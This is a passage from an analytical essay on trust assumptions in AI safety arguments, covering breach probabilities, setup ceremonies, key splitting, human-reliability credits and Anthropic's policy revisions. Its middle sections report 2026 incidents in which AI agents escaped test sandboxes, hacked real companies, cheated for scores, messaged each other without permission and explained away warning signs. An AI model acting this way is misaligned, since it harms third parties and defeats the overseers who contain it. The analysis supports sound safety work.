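Suppose that n people could each breach an assumption, and that each does so with probability p during the period that the safety argument covers. Suppose also that they act independently, so that one person's conduct carries no information about another's. One person behaves with probability 1 − p, and all of them behave with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

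1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach, the result is as follows.

| Number of people | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

To keep the chance at 1 per cent with 5,000 people, p would have to be about two in a million. An employer might reasonably put p at one in a thousand for a colleague of many years, but it is hard to see what could justify two in a million for anyone. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the operator would need about 1.5 million comparable cases without a breach to be 95 per cent confident that p was that low.

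The chance of a breach rises with time as well as with the number of people. If 20 staff members each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach per year, the chance of at least one breach is 2 per cent in the first year and 18 per cent over ten years. This is why the working definition includes the question of whether enforcement will last as long as the guarantee.

An average value of p can also mislead, because it understates the risk whenever some people are more likely than others to breach the assumption. If 4,999 people would never breach it and one would do so with probability one half, the average is 1 in 10,000. The formula then gives a 39 per cent chance of a breach, but the true figure is 50 per cent. For a given average, the risk is lowest when everyone is equally reliable.

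Enforcement can lower both the number of people who could breach an assumption (n) and the chance that each of them does (p). Restricting access to a closed group keeps n small. If p is 0.001 before enforcement and the operator stops 99 per cent of attempted breaches, the chance that at least one gets through is 4.9 per cent with 5,000 people and about 0.02 per cent with 20. For an uncontrolled assumption, the operator can't change either number and usually doesn't know them, so the formula shows only that the risk is higher than the good character of most people would suggest.

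### People who mean well

A breach doesn't require bad intentions, though most employers look for them when they decide whom to trust. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take some step alone. Each person estimates the value of the step and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, the step still happens whenever at least one person overestimates it enough to think it is positive. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it becomes more likely as the group grows.

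In their model, each estimate is the true value V plus a random error, and the errors are independent. With F(d) as the probability that an error is at most d, the chance that one person wrongly favours a harmful step is

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of N people does so is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent. With four people the chance that somebody acts is already about 50 per cent, and with ten it is about 82 per cent. Nobody in the model is biased. The trouble is that the person who acts is the one with the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

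One of the historical cases Bostrom and colleagues discuss is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to judge whether that was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, made a mistake in 1859 when he imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia for "a touch of home" and some hunting. Many other people could have done so before him but hadn't.

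An AI company that screens its staff for debts and criminal records might still miss a researcher who publishes a model because she sincerely believes that secrecy is more dangerous. She may be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and accept that people acting alone have sometimes done a great deal of good. But if the safety argument assumes that nobody publishes the model, her publishing it makes that assumption false even if she is right.

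"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity, which tells people who could each take a step alone to make themselves less likely to do so. They might share their information first, hold a vote, or act only if their estimate clears a higher bar, which in one worked example is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. These remedies work as intended only if everyone who could act adopts them, so a safety argument that relies on one makes another assumption about the same people's conduct. That may be reasonable in a small profession. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. But if any of several countries could take the step, assuming that everyone obeys national law doesn't help, because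 the country whose government is most optimistic about the step is the most likely to allow it.

### When people fail together

The calculations so far assume that people act independently, but they often don't, because they read the same news and work for the same managers. Suppose that nobody breaches an assumption in 99 periods out of 100, but in the remaining period a rumour that the company is about to close gives each of 5,000 people a 10 per cent chance of breaching it. Each person's overall chance of a breach in any given period is still one in a thousand, but the chance of at least one breach falls from 99.3 per cent to 1 per cent.

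That helps the operator if a single breach would be a catastrophe. But the average number of breaches per period is still five, and they now arrive about 500 at a time, so a security team that can deal with two incidents a week may not cope. Correlation also can't bring the chance of a breach below one person's chance of 0.1 per cent.

When people's failures tend to coincide, a safety argument that requires everyone to behave can be more likely to hold, but one that requires only one person to behave is at risk because everyone may fail together.

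### From everyone to someone

Buterin classifies systems by how many people have to behave as expected, and out of how many. An "N of N" system requires everyone to do so, which he calls the "dystopian" case. "N/2 of N" requires a majority, and "1 of N" requires only one person. In a "0 of N" system, the user depends on nobody else. He considers "1 of N" much closer to "0 of N" than to a majority. He also asks what motives people need in order to behave as expected, and how badly the system fails if they don't.

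With 20 people who behave independently, the difference between these requirements is enormous.

| Requirement | Chance of failure if each person is honest with probability 0.5 | Chance of failure if each is honest with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 must be honest | 99.9999% | 88% |
| At least 11 must be honest | 59% | About 7 in a million |
| At least one must be honest | About 1 in a million | 1 in 100 billion billion |

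A safeguard that needs a majority of 20 people to act honestly works very well if they are fairly honest, but badly if each one decides by coin toss. A safeguard that needs only one of them to act honestly works even then, because it fails only if all 20 act dishonestly, and the chance of that is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

Blockchains typically need a majority to be honest, or more than two thirds with some protocols. *The Threshold Adversary* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) points out that this requirement usually has to hold the whole time the system runs. It also describes a way to support the requirement. If participants have to deposit coins that the system itself issues, the system can take some of them from anyone it catches cheating, without knowing who they are. This suggests refining the working definition so that "known" in its first condition can mean known well enough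 to be punished. But punishment only discourages a breach, so an operator facing irreversible harm would still need to stop the breach in time.

Requiring only one honest person is possible if nobody ever holds the whole of the dangerous thing. Cryptographers do this in what they call a setup ceremony. Some cryptographic systems need a public value that somebody computes from a secret number, and anyone who knows the number afterwards can forge proofs, which in a digital currency may mean creating money. In a ceremony, the participants build the public value jointly, starting from a public number g. The first participant picks a secret s₁ and publishes g to the power s₁. The next raises that to the power s₂, and so on, until the result is

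g^(s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ).

Cryptographers choose mathematical groups in which working back from this result to the exponent is infeasible, so a forger needs every factor to know the exponent. If one participant deletes theirs, the others can't recover the exponent even by pooling everything they have. Real ceremonies publish a longer list of values but rest on the same principle. *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (2026) still uses this principle, and notes that hacking some participants later doesn't undo the result.

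Nobody can check that a participant deleted their secret, and the participants may be strangers, so "everyone deletes their secret" is unenforceable by the working definition. The design does not depend on that assumption. It also removes most of the problem of time, because once one honest participant has irretrievably deleted a secret, nothing anyone does later can bring it back. People who distrust everyone else can take part themselves, and then they need to trust only their own deletion, their own equipment and the mathematics.

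In 2023 Ethereum ran a 208-day ceremony that collected 141,416 contributions. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* (2023), it could fail if every participant colluded or if every version of the software contained a bug.

### What the participants share

The Ethereum Foundation (2024) found that many of the 141,416 contributions came from linked addresses controlled by single entities. These contributions did no harm, as it points out, but they added less assurance than their number implies. If all the contributions had come from separate people who each had an even chance of being honest, the risk that everyone was dishonest would be negligible. But if 20 contributions come from four people, each honest with probability 0.5, the chance that all four are dishonest is 1 in 16.

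Shared equipment can do more damage than shared ownership. In the earlier example of 20 separate people with even odds, adding a 1 per cent chance that they all use software that secretly leaks their numbers raises the risk of failure from one in a million to slightly over 1 per cent. Adding another thousand participants with the same software would still leave the risk at 1 per cent. Coral's seven hidden keys in the MIRI dialogue had the same weakness.

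The digital currency Zcash is a real example. In Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, the organiser says that the participants were himself and five people he trusted to be ethical and careful with security. Only one of the six had to delete their secret for the ceremony to succeed. Pruden and Matlala (2021) report that critics objected to the limited participation, which was hard to avoid because the method required the organisers to name everyone in advance. According to CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater*, all six also worked from the same instructions about which hardware to use and how to download the software. One of them, Peter Todd, stressed that the ceremony could fail without collusion, because somebody could compromise all the participants against their will. He later withdrew his account of his own precautions until the project answered questions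 about its deterministic builds, which are supposed to let anyone confirm that a program matches its published source code.

In March 2018, a cryptographer at Zcash discovered that the underlying algorithm produced extra values by mistake (Sophos, *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting*, 2019). The ceremony's public transcript included these values, and anyone who had the transcript could have used them to forge money. Electric Coin Company says it monitored the total funds and found no sign that anyone did. The system would have been open to forgery even if all six participants had been honest and deleted their secrets perfectly.

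Ethereum's organisers tried to make its participants less alike. People could use the ordinary website, choose one of several independently written programs, or write their own. Fourteen special contributions used unusual sources of randomness, including a satellite, a chemical explosion and a dog's dinner. The Ethereum Foundation says that different hardware and software limited the risk of a common failure. These measures would not have protected against a flaw in the mathematics that all the programs implemented.

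So the number of people is a poor guide to how safe such an arrangement is. Zanolini's University of Bern thesis describes a better one from research on distributed systems, a list of the sets of participants who could fail together. For an AI company, one set might be everyone with the same model of laptop, and another everyone who reports to the same director. If any set includes all the people the safety argument depends on, hiring more people who belong to that set won't help.

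An operator can apply the idea of the ceremony to powers that it can divide before it hands them out. For example, it could encrypt the stored weights and split the key among five members of staff. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt or hacked, and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when the operator needs the key. If all five parts are necessary, the chance of theft is about 3 in a billion, because all five people must be corrupt or hacked, but the operator can't open its own file 41 per cent of the time. If any three parts are enough, the chance of theft rises to about 8 in 100,000 and the operator is locked out less than 1 per cent of the time. A ceremony avoids this trade-off because nobody ever needs the secret again. *Trust-efficient design*, from the developers of the blockchain system Arbitrum, treats every trust assumption as a drawback that a designer may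 accept for a large enough benefit. Here the operator accepts a greater risk of theft so that it can open the file when it needs to.

Splitting the key protects only the encrypted file. While the model is running on the company's servers, server administrators may be able to reach the weights without the key. Splitting the key also doesn't restrain outsiders who already have a complete copy of the weights, or enough skill and computing power to build a similar model. Any one of these people can act alone, so the safety argument still requires all of them to behave.

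## Staff who are supposed to follow a procedure

An operator has more power over its own staff and contractors than over anyone else in its safety argument. It knows who they are, writes their instructions and controls many of the machines they work on. For example, it may assume that staff will cut a test environment off from the internet before an AI model practises hacking in it. The staff form a closed group, a firewall can block the connection, and an engineer can test the block in seconds and keep testing it while the work goes on. The assumption is therefore enforceable by the working definition, which means only that the operator could make it true. In 2026 several of the largest AI developers learned that nobody had made sure their test environments were cut off.

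Before releasing a model, developers run tests called evaluations to find out what it can do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of information on a simulated network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The developer often switches off the safeguards that would stop a customer from using the model this way, because those safeguards would hide the ability the developer wants to measure. The argument that the test is safe then rests mostly on the model being isolated from real systems.

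### An open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how the company's Claude models got out of cybersecurity tests and into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the models did have access without either company knowing.

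Anthropic says someone could have caught the error by testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs while they ran, or reading more of the transcripts and network records afterwards. These checks are not equally good, because an open connection is much easier to find than the rare harm that results from it. The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so a person who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. An engineer who tried to open an outside web page from one of the affected machines would probably have found the fault at the first attempt.

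Anthropic discovered the error because its rival OpenAI disclosed a more serious breach. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The first known incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

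Other developers used Irregular too. On 29 July it told OpenAI that a misconfiguration had let OpenAI's models onto the internet during tests that should have been offline. Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August. Google's case dates from May, when its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular notified the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the incident in September, after a newspaper had reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need to announce the matter because, in its view, its safety checks had worked as intended. Google meant that Gemini had stopped each time, although the isolation had not worked as intended.

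### Two companies and one check

Anthropic describes the cause as a misunderstanding between two companies. Meta's spokesperson, whom Willison (2026) quotes from news coverage, called it "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Both descriptions could be accurate, but they differ on who had the duty to check. A developer that sees isolation as the contractor's job will not test it, and a contractor waiting for the developer to specify isolation may not provide it.

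The contractor also had reasons to leave connections open. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes essential to a realistic test, since real attackers use the internet. An engineer who sees an open connection therefore can't tell whether it is a mistake without knowing what the customer agreed to for that test. Irregular now plans a clearer process for recording each test's set-up and assumptions and agreeing on them with the customer. In the terms of the previous section, Anthropic's safety argument had a rely condition, and the two companies had not settled who guaranteed it.

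A second slip made one of the scenarios worse. Irregular's engineers had invented a company for the models to attack, and its name matched a real internet domain. They usually check for this but missed it this time, which Irregular attributes to "human oversight". Irregular adds that customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours and that a round of testing involves thousands of simulations. The matching name would have done no harm on an isolated network, but the connection was open, so the models had a real target.

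Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and is expanding its manual review of what models do. It has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment and wants to recheck invented names before each run. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Google's vice president of security engineering said the company had worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers.

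Outsiders can't easily tell how effective these changes will be. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular gave no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria for verifying them. He also pointed out that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name: staff overlooked the domain, it was too obscure to find, and new domains keep appearing. Rechecking names before each run would help only with the last of these. Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how far the error spread. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different one. Anyone making a safety argument that depends on Irregular's staff would need to know which is right, because several faulty set-ups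 might reflect a habit rather than a single slip.

### A warning that staff had seen

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the escape to previously unknown flaws in a software service that the agents could reach from their sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Staff had assumed that the agents could reach neither the internet nor one another, and they had some reason to, because OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. This breach differs from the incidents at Meta and Anthropic, which resulted from configuration errors, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) makes the same distinction.

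In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

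On 4 July the agents' activity brought the software service down. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The evaluations then resumed. But the leaders who handled the incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although colleagues had seen it in May. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and running their own code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's investigators connected the two events on 20 July.

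Neither OpenAI nor Axios reports that the on-call staff broke a rule. OpenAI's remedy includes clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests that the old rules left these questions open. If so, the assumption that staff follow the procedure may have been true throughout June but gave no protection, because the procedure didn't require anyone to stop. The team in May may also have had no rule about whom to tell if they noticed something odd.

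OpenAI also has programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these evaluations. After testing them on records of the incident, it concluded that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That result is encouraging about the monitors, but a page might not have prevented the breach, because an alert had already reached staff on 27 June and the run had continued.

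For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a fail-safe default of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, whereas in June the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. In OpenAI's account, people still do the pausing and fully automatic shutdown is a later goal, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes the pause as automatic. Until shutdown is fully automatic, a safety argument that relies on this rule also assumes that staff will follow it.

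There is little independent evidence about these decisions. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the sighting in May or the decision in June, for which the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

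### How long it took to notice

A fourth testing body, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), began an evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Some of the agents went beyond the networks they had permission to attack. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, says AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

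| Case | First known activity outside the test | What brought it to light or ended it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | January | Anthropic's review, 23 July | About six months |
| Google's model at Irregular | May | Irregular's notice to developers, late July | Two to three months |
| OpenAI's agents | 26 May (internet access) | A security alert and the end of the runs, 19 July | Nearly eight weeks |
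| AISI's evaluation | 25 July at the earliest | Security monitoring, 28 July | Three days at most |

One explanation is that AISI knew its connection was open and so had a reason to watch it, while staff who believe a network is sealed have no reason to look for traffic leaving it. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI had disclosed its breach on 21 July, and anyone running hacking tests that week was probably more alert than usual.

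Monitoring a hacking test is also hard because the model is supposed to do suspicious things. Irregular says that its incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that existing monitoring tools also flag most of the legitimate activity. Suppose that one run in 10,000 goes wrong and that a monitor flags every bad run and 5 per cent of the good ones. Over 10,000 runs, it raises about 501 alerts, of which one is real. A person who has correctly dismissed 300 of them will probably dismiss the next one too. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that a testing company should have solved this problem before selling the service. That is a fair criticism, but the same arithmetic applies to any company that asks people to read such alerts, however diligent they are.

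### What the developers put down to the models

Staff errors only partly explain these incidents. In July, Anthropic thought that its own cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the models had been told something false and seemed to have believed it. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. In a simulated version of the most worrying case, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

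OpenAI likewise attributes much of the incident to how its models behaved. The agents cheated to get a better score, rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI also found that one of its training runs had reinforced some of the cheating. These are faults in training and in the choice of tasks, and a more careful on-call engineer would not have removed them.

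A safety argument should list the two kinds of failure separately. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, so a correct set-up would have been enough whatever the models were like. OpenAI's staff had set up a sandbox that passed its tests, and the agents still got out. In that case, the argument relied on people only at the second stage, to recognise the escape and stop the run.

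### How other industries count human action

Aviation has a well-documented example of a safety argument that relied too much on people. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. A faulty sensor triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a report on the assumptions behind Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it with the controls and procedures they already knew.

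Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, move as it would if MCAS misfired, and observing how pilots responded. But it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause MCAS to misfire. On the accident flights, the bad sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with other alerts and conflicting instrument readings. The crews had to find the important problem among several, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that the US aviation regulator have Boeing reassess the aircraft, accounting for the combined effect of all the possible alerts.

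On the flight before the first crash, another crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. This shows that pilots could handle the fault, but a safety assessment must also establish how often they would. OpenAI's responders were in a similar position in late June, when they received the alert about the message board while also running a test designed to produce suspicious behaviour.

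The chemical industry assigns failure rates to human actions. In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply that by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published the standard guide to the method in 2001. Analysts commonly assume that an operator (here, the person in the control room) will fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, so they credit the response with reducing risk tenfold. They can claim this credit only if the alarm is clear, the operator has a written instruction and enough time to carry it out, and the response does not depend on the equipment that has just failed. EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, advises against claiming a failure rate below one in 100 for any operator action, however simple.

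Under those rules, the alert of 27 June would probably have received no credit. The staff had plenty of time, since the break-in at Hugging Face was two weeks away, but they seem to have had no instructions on what to do.

Makers of medical devices face a stricter rule about warnings. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, puts safe design first, protective measures second, and safety information and training for users last. The European edition of 2012 added that manufacturers may not count the information they give users as reducing risk any further, because European law already requires them to tell users about the remaining risks, and telling someone about a risk doesn't make it smaller. The 2019 edition still allows safety information as a last resort, but the manufacturer has to verify that each measure works. An AI developer that writes "this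 environment must be offline" in a contractor's instructions is giving this kind of information. Under the 2012 rule, the developer could not count that instruction as reducing risk in its safety argument until someone tested the connection.

### From a thousandfold to tenfold

The amount of credit makes a large difference to what an operator can claim. Suppose a contractor sets up 200 hacking evaluations a year, and one in 50 has an internet connection that it shouldn't have. That is four faulty set-ups a year. An engineer checks each one before it starts. Suppose also that one in 20 of the faulty set-ups that get past the engineer leads to a break-in at a real organisation. The expected number of break-ins per year is

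4 × (chance that the engineer misses the fault) × 0.05.

| Credit for the engineer's check | Faults missed | Break-ins per year | One break-in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| 100-fold | 1 in 100 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| Tenfold | 1 in 10 | 0.02 | 50 years |

The evaluations, the model and the engineer are the same in every row. If the operator has promised no more than one break-in per 1,000 years, the first row easily meets the target and the last misses it by a factor of 20. An automatic test could close that gap by trying to reach an outside address before each evaluation and blocking the run if it got an answer. To meet the target in the last row, the test would have to catch 19 of every 20 faults that the engineer misses, which seems achievable for a program that repeats one simple check.

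Adding a second engineer is a more tempting remedy but a weaker one. Two people who each miss one fault in ten would together miss one in 100 if their mistakes were independent. But if half of each person's misses come from a mistake in a document they both read, both will miss a fault about 5 per cent of the time. A safety argument can then credit the pair with a nineteenfold reduction in faults instead of a hundredfold one. In the Irregular incidents, staff at two companies could have caught the error, but both groups were working from the same misunderstanding. People also tend to check less carefully when they know a colleague will check again.

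### Evidence for relying on staff

An operator that wants credit for a human check could measure it by planting faults in its own evaluations, for instance by leaving a connection open to a harmless server that it controls, and counting how many the staff find. If they find all of 29 planted faults, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than one in ten. To support a claim of one in 1,000, they would have to find nearly 3,000 without a miss. A contractor with 200 set-ups a year could run the first test within a few months, but the second would take 15 years even if it planted a fault in every set-up. This is a good reason to limit that credit to about tenfold, however careful people are thought to be.

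The operator has to plant the faults in realistic conditions, or it will repeat Boeing's mistake. At Irregular, that would mean a customer waiting for results within 48 hours and logs full of legitimate attacks. The staff should know that drills happen but not when, because a drill they expect measures how well they check when they know someone is watching.

Responding to an alert needs its own test, because finding a problem and stopping a run are different skills. The operator could record how long responders take to pause a run after being paged, both at night and during the day. It should also count how often they pause a run that turns out to be harmless. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which tells people to pause when in doubt, a year with no needless pauses would be a bad sign. Unless the alerts are remarkably accurate, it would mean that responders are talking themselves out of pausing.

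Drill results go out of date. A test of last year's staff is weak evidence of how a new contractor will act, and a more capable model may leave less time to react. Each set of results therefore needs an expiry date, and the operator has to repeat the drills when the people, the model or the set-up changes. The safety argument then also assumes that management will keep paying for the drills.

Someone other than the operator should be able to see the evidence, including the embarrassing parts. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further than OpenAI's week-long window. For an initial eight weeks, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Questioning employees matters most, because a transcript shows what a model did but not why nobody tested the connection.

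## Promises about what an organisation will do later

Staff drills are useful only while management keeps paying for them, so a safety argument that relies on drills assumes that this will continue. Many safety arguments contain similar predictions by the operator about its own behaviour, such as that it will stop training if tests go badly, keep the filters running next year, or never publish the model's weights. A reviewer might accept these premises without much thought because an operator seems to control its own actions.

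These premises look enforceable under the working definition, because the operator knows who it is and can prevent a breach by not committing one, but the company may change a great deal before it has to keep its promise. In three years it may have a new chief executive, different shareholders and a rival it is afraid of. A firewall blocks a connection today whatever the engineer would prefer, but a promise to block connections in 2029 depends on whoever is making the decisions then. If that person breaks the promise, there may be nobody outside the company in a position to object.

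A company that promises to stop after a bad test result has to keep that promise when stopping is most expensive, because a dangerously capable model is often also the company's most capable one, and the one it most wants to sell. A company that considers only its own interest will keep the promise if breaking it would cost more, in lost reputation, departing staff and fines, than keeping it. Suppose breaking the promise would cost $1 billion, and a delay would cost $200 million in the year the company makes the promise but $5 billion in the year it has to keep it. The company could make the promise sincerely and later have a strong financial reason to break it.

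Management must decide in every budget whether to keep paying for safeguards. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that it cuts them, the chance that they last ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A promise never to publish the weights has no end date, and a single breach by a later board would be permanent, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

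Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote in the original text that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The second version, from October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

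Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. What remains of the pledge is set out in an appendix and mostly concerns "highly capable" models, which the February version defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

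| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic has or soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
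| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The appendix contains no commitment for cases where a close competitor has weak safeguards. Such cases may well be the usual ones, and they are also where the public would most want somebody to stop. Anthropic thinks stopping on its own would make matters worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. On that view, whether Anthropic pauses depends on its rivals' conduct, which it doesn't control, and on its own judgement of that conduct. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

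Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons for the change. First, its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the stricter requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered the highest of RAND's own security standards "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

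These are respectable reasons, but any company that found its pledge burdensome could have given them. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is sincere about such reasons or just wants to drop the pledge. Anthropic says that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the pledge before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

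### Whether it was ever a promise

Supporters and critics of the old policy both compared it to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic employee, says the comparison was always wrong. The company could revise the policy at any time, and earlier versions said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The defence also says that people could easily get the wrong impression, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

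A reader replying to the same post on the forum LessWrong said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and that he should hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments and some of them now consider safety commitments from any AI developer worthless.

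Both sides can be right about what they heard and read. For a safety argument, the written terms matter more, since a promise that its maker may revise lasts only as long as its maker wants it to. Ulysses had ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked them to untie him. Anthropic, by contrast, may revise its policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that the company set up.

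By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy eight times in under 34 months. In May 2025, the same month it first applied the third-level safeguards to its models, it added sophisticated insiders to the list of attackers whom its third-level security standard need not stop. It argued that the dangers in question were more likely to come from many users getting round the safeguards than from a few employees stealing a model. The July 2026 revision clarified that a model does not cross the threshold for having automated AI research if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. That threshold defines "highly capable", so rewording it can change when the remaining commitments apply without changing the commitments themselves.

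Some changes strengthened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The company credits the original policy with making it develop better filters, because staff treated the safeguards as a condition of launching a model. So a pledge can change what a company does for as long as the company keeps it. But a five-year safety argument that relied on the 2023 version would have lost that premise after 29 months.

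### The pauses of 2026

Within months of dropping its pledge, Anthropic did pause some of its work. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it halted external hacking evaluations after that summer's test incidents and stopped using its riskier reward-based training environments for several weeks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reward-based training meant for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

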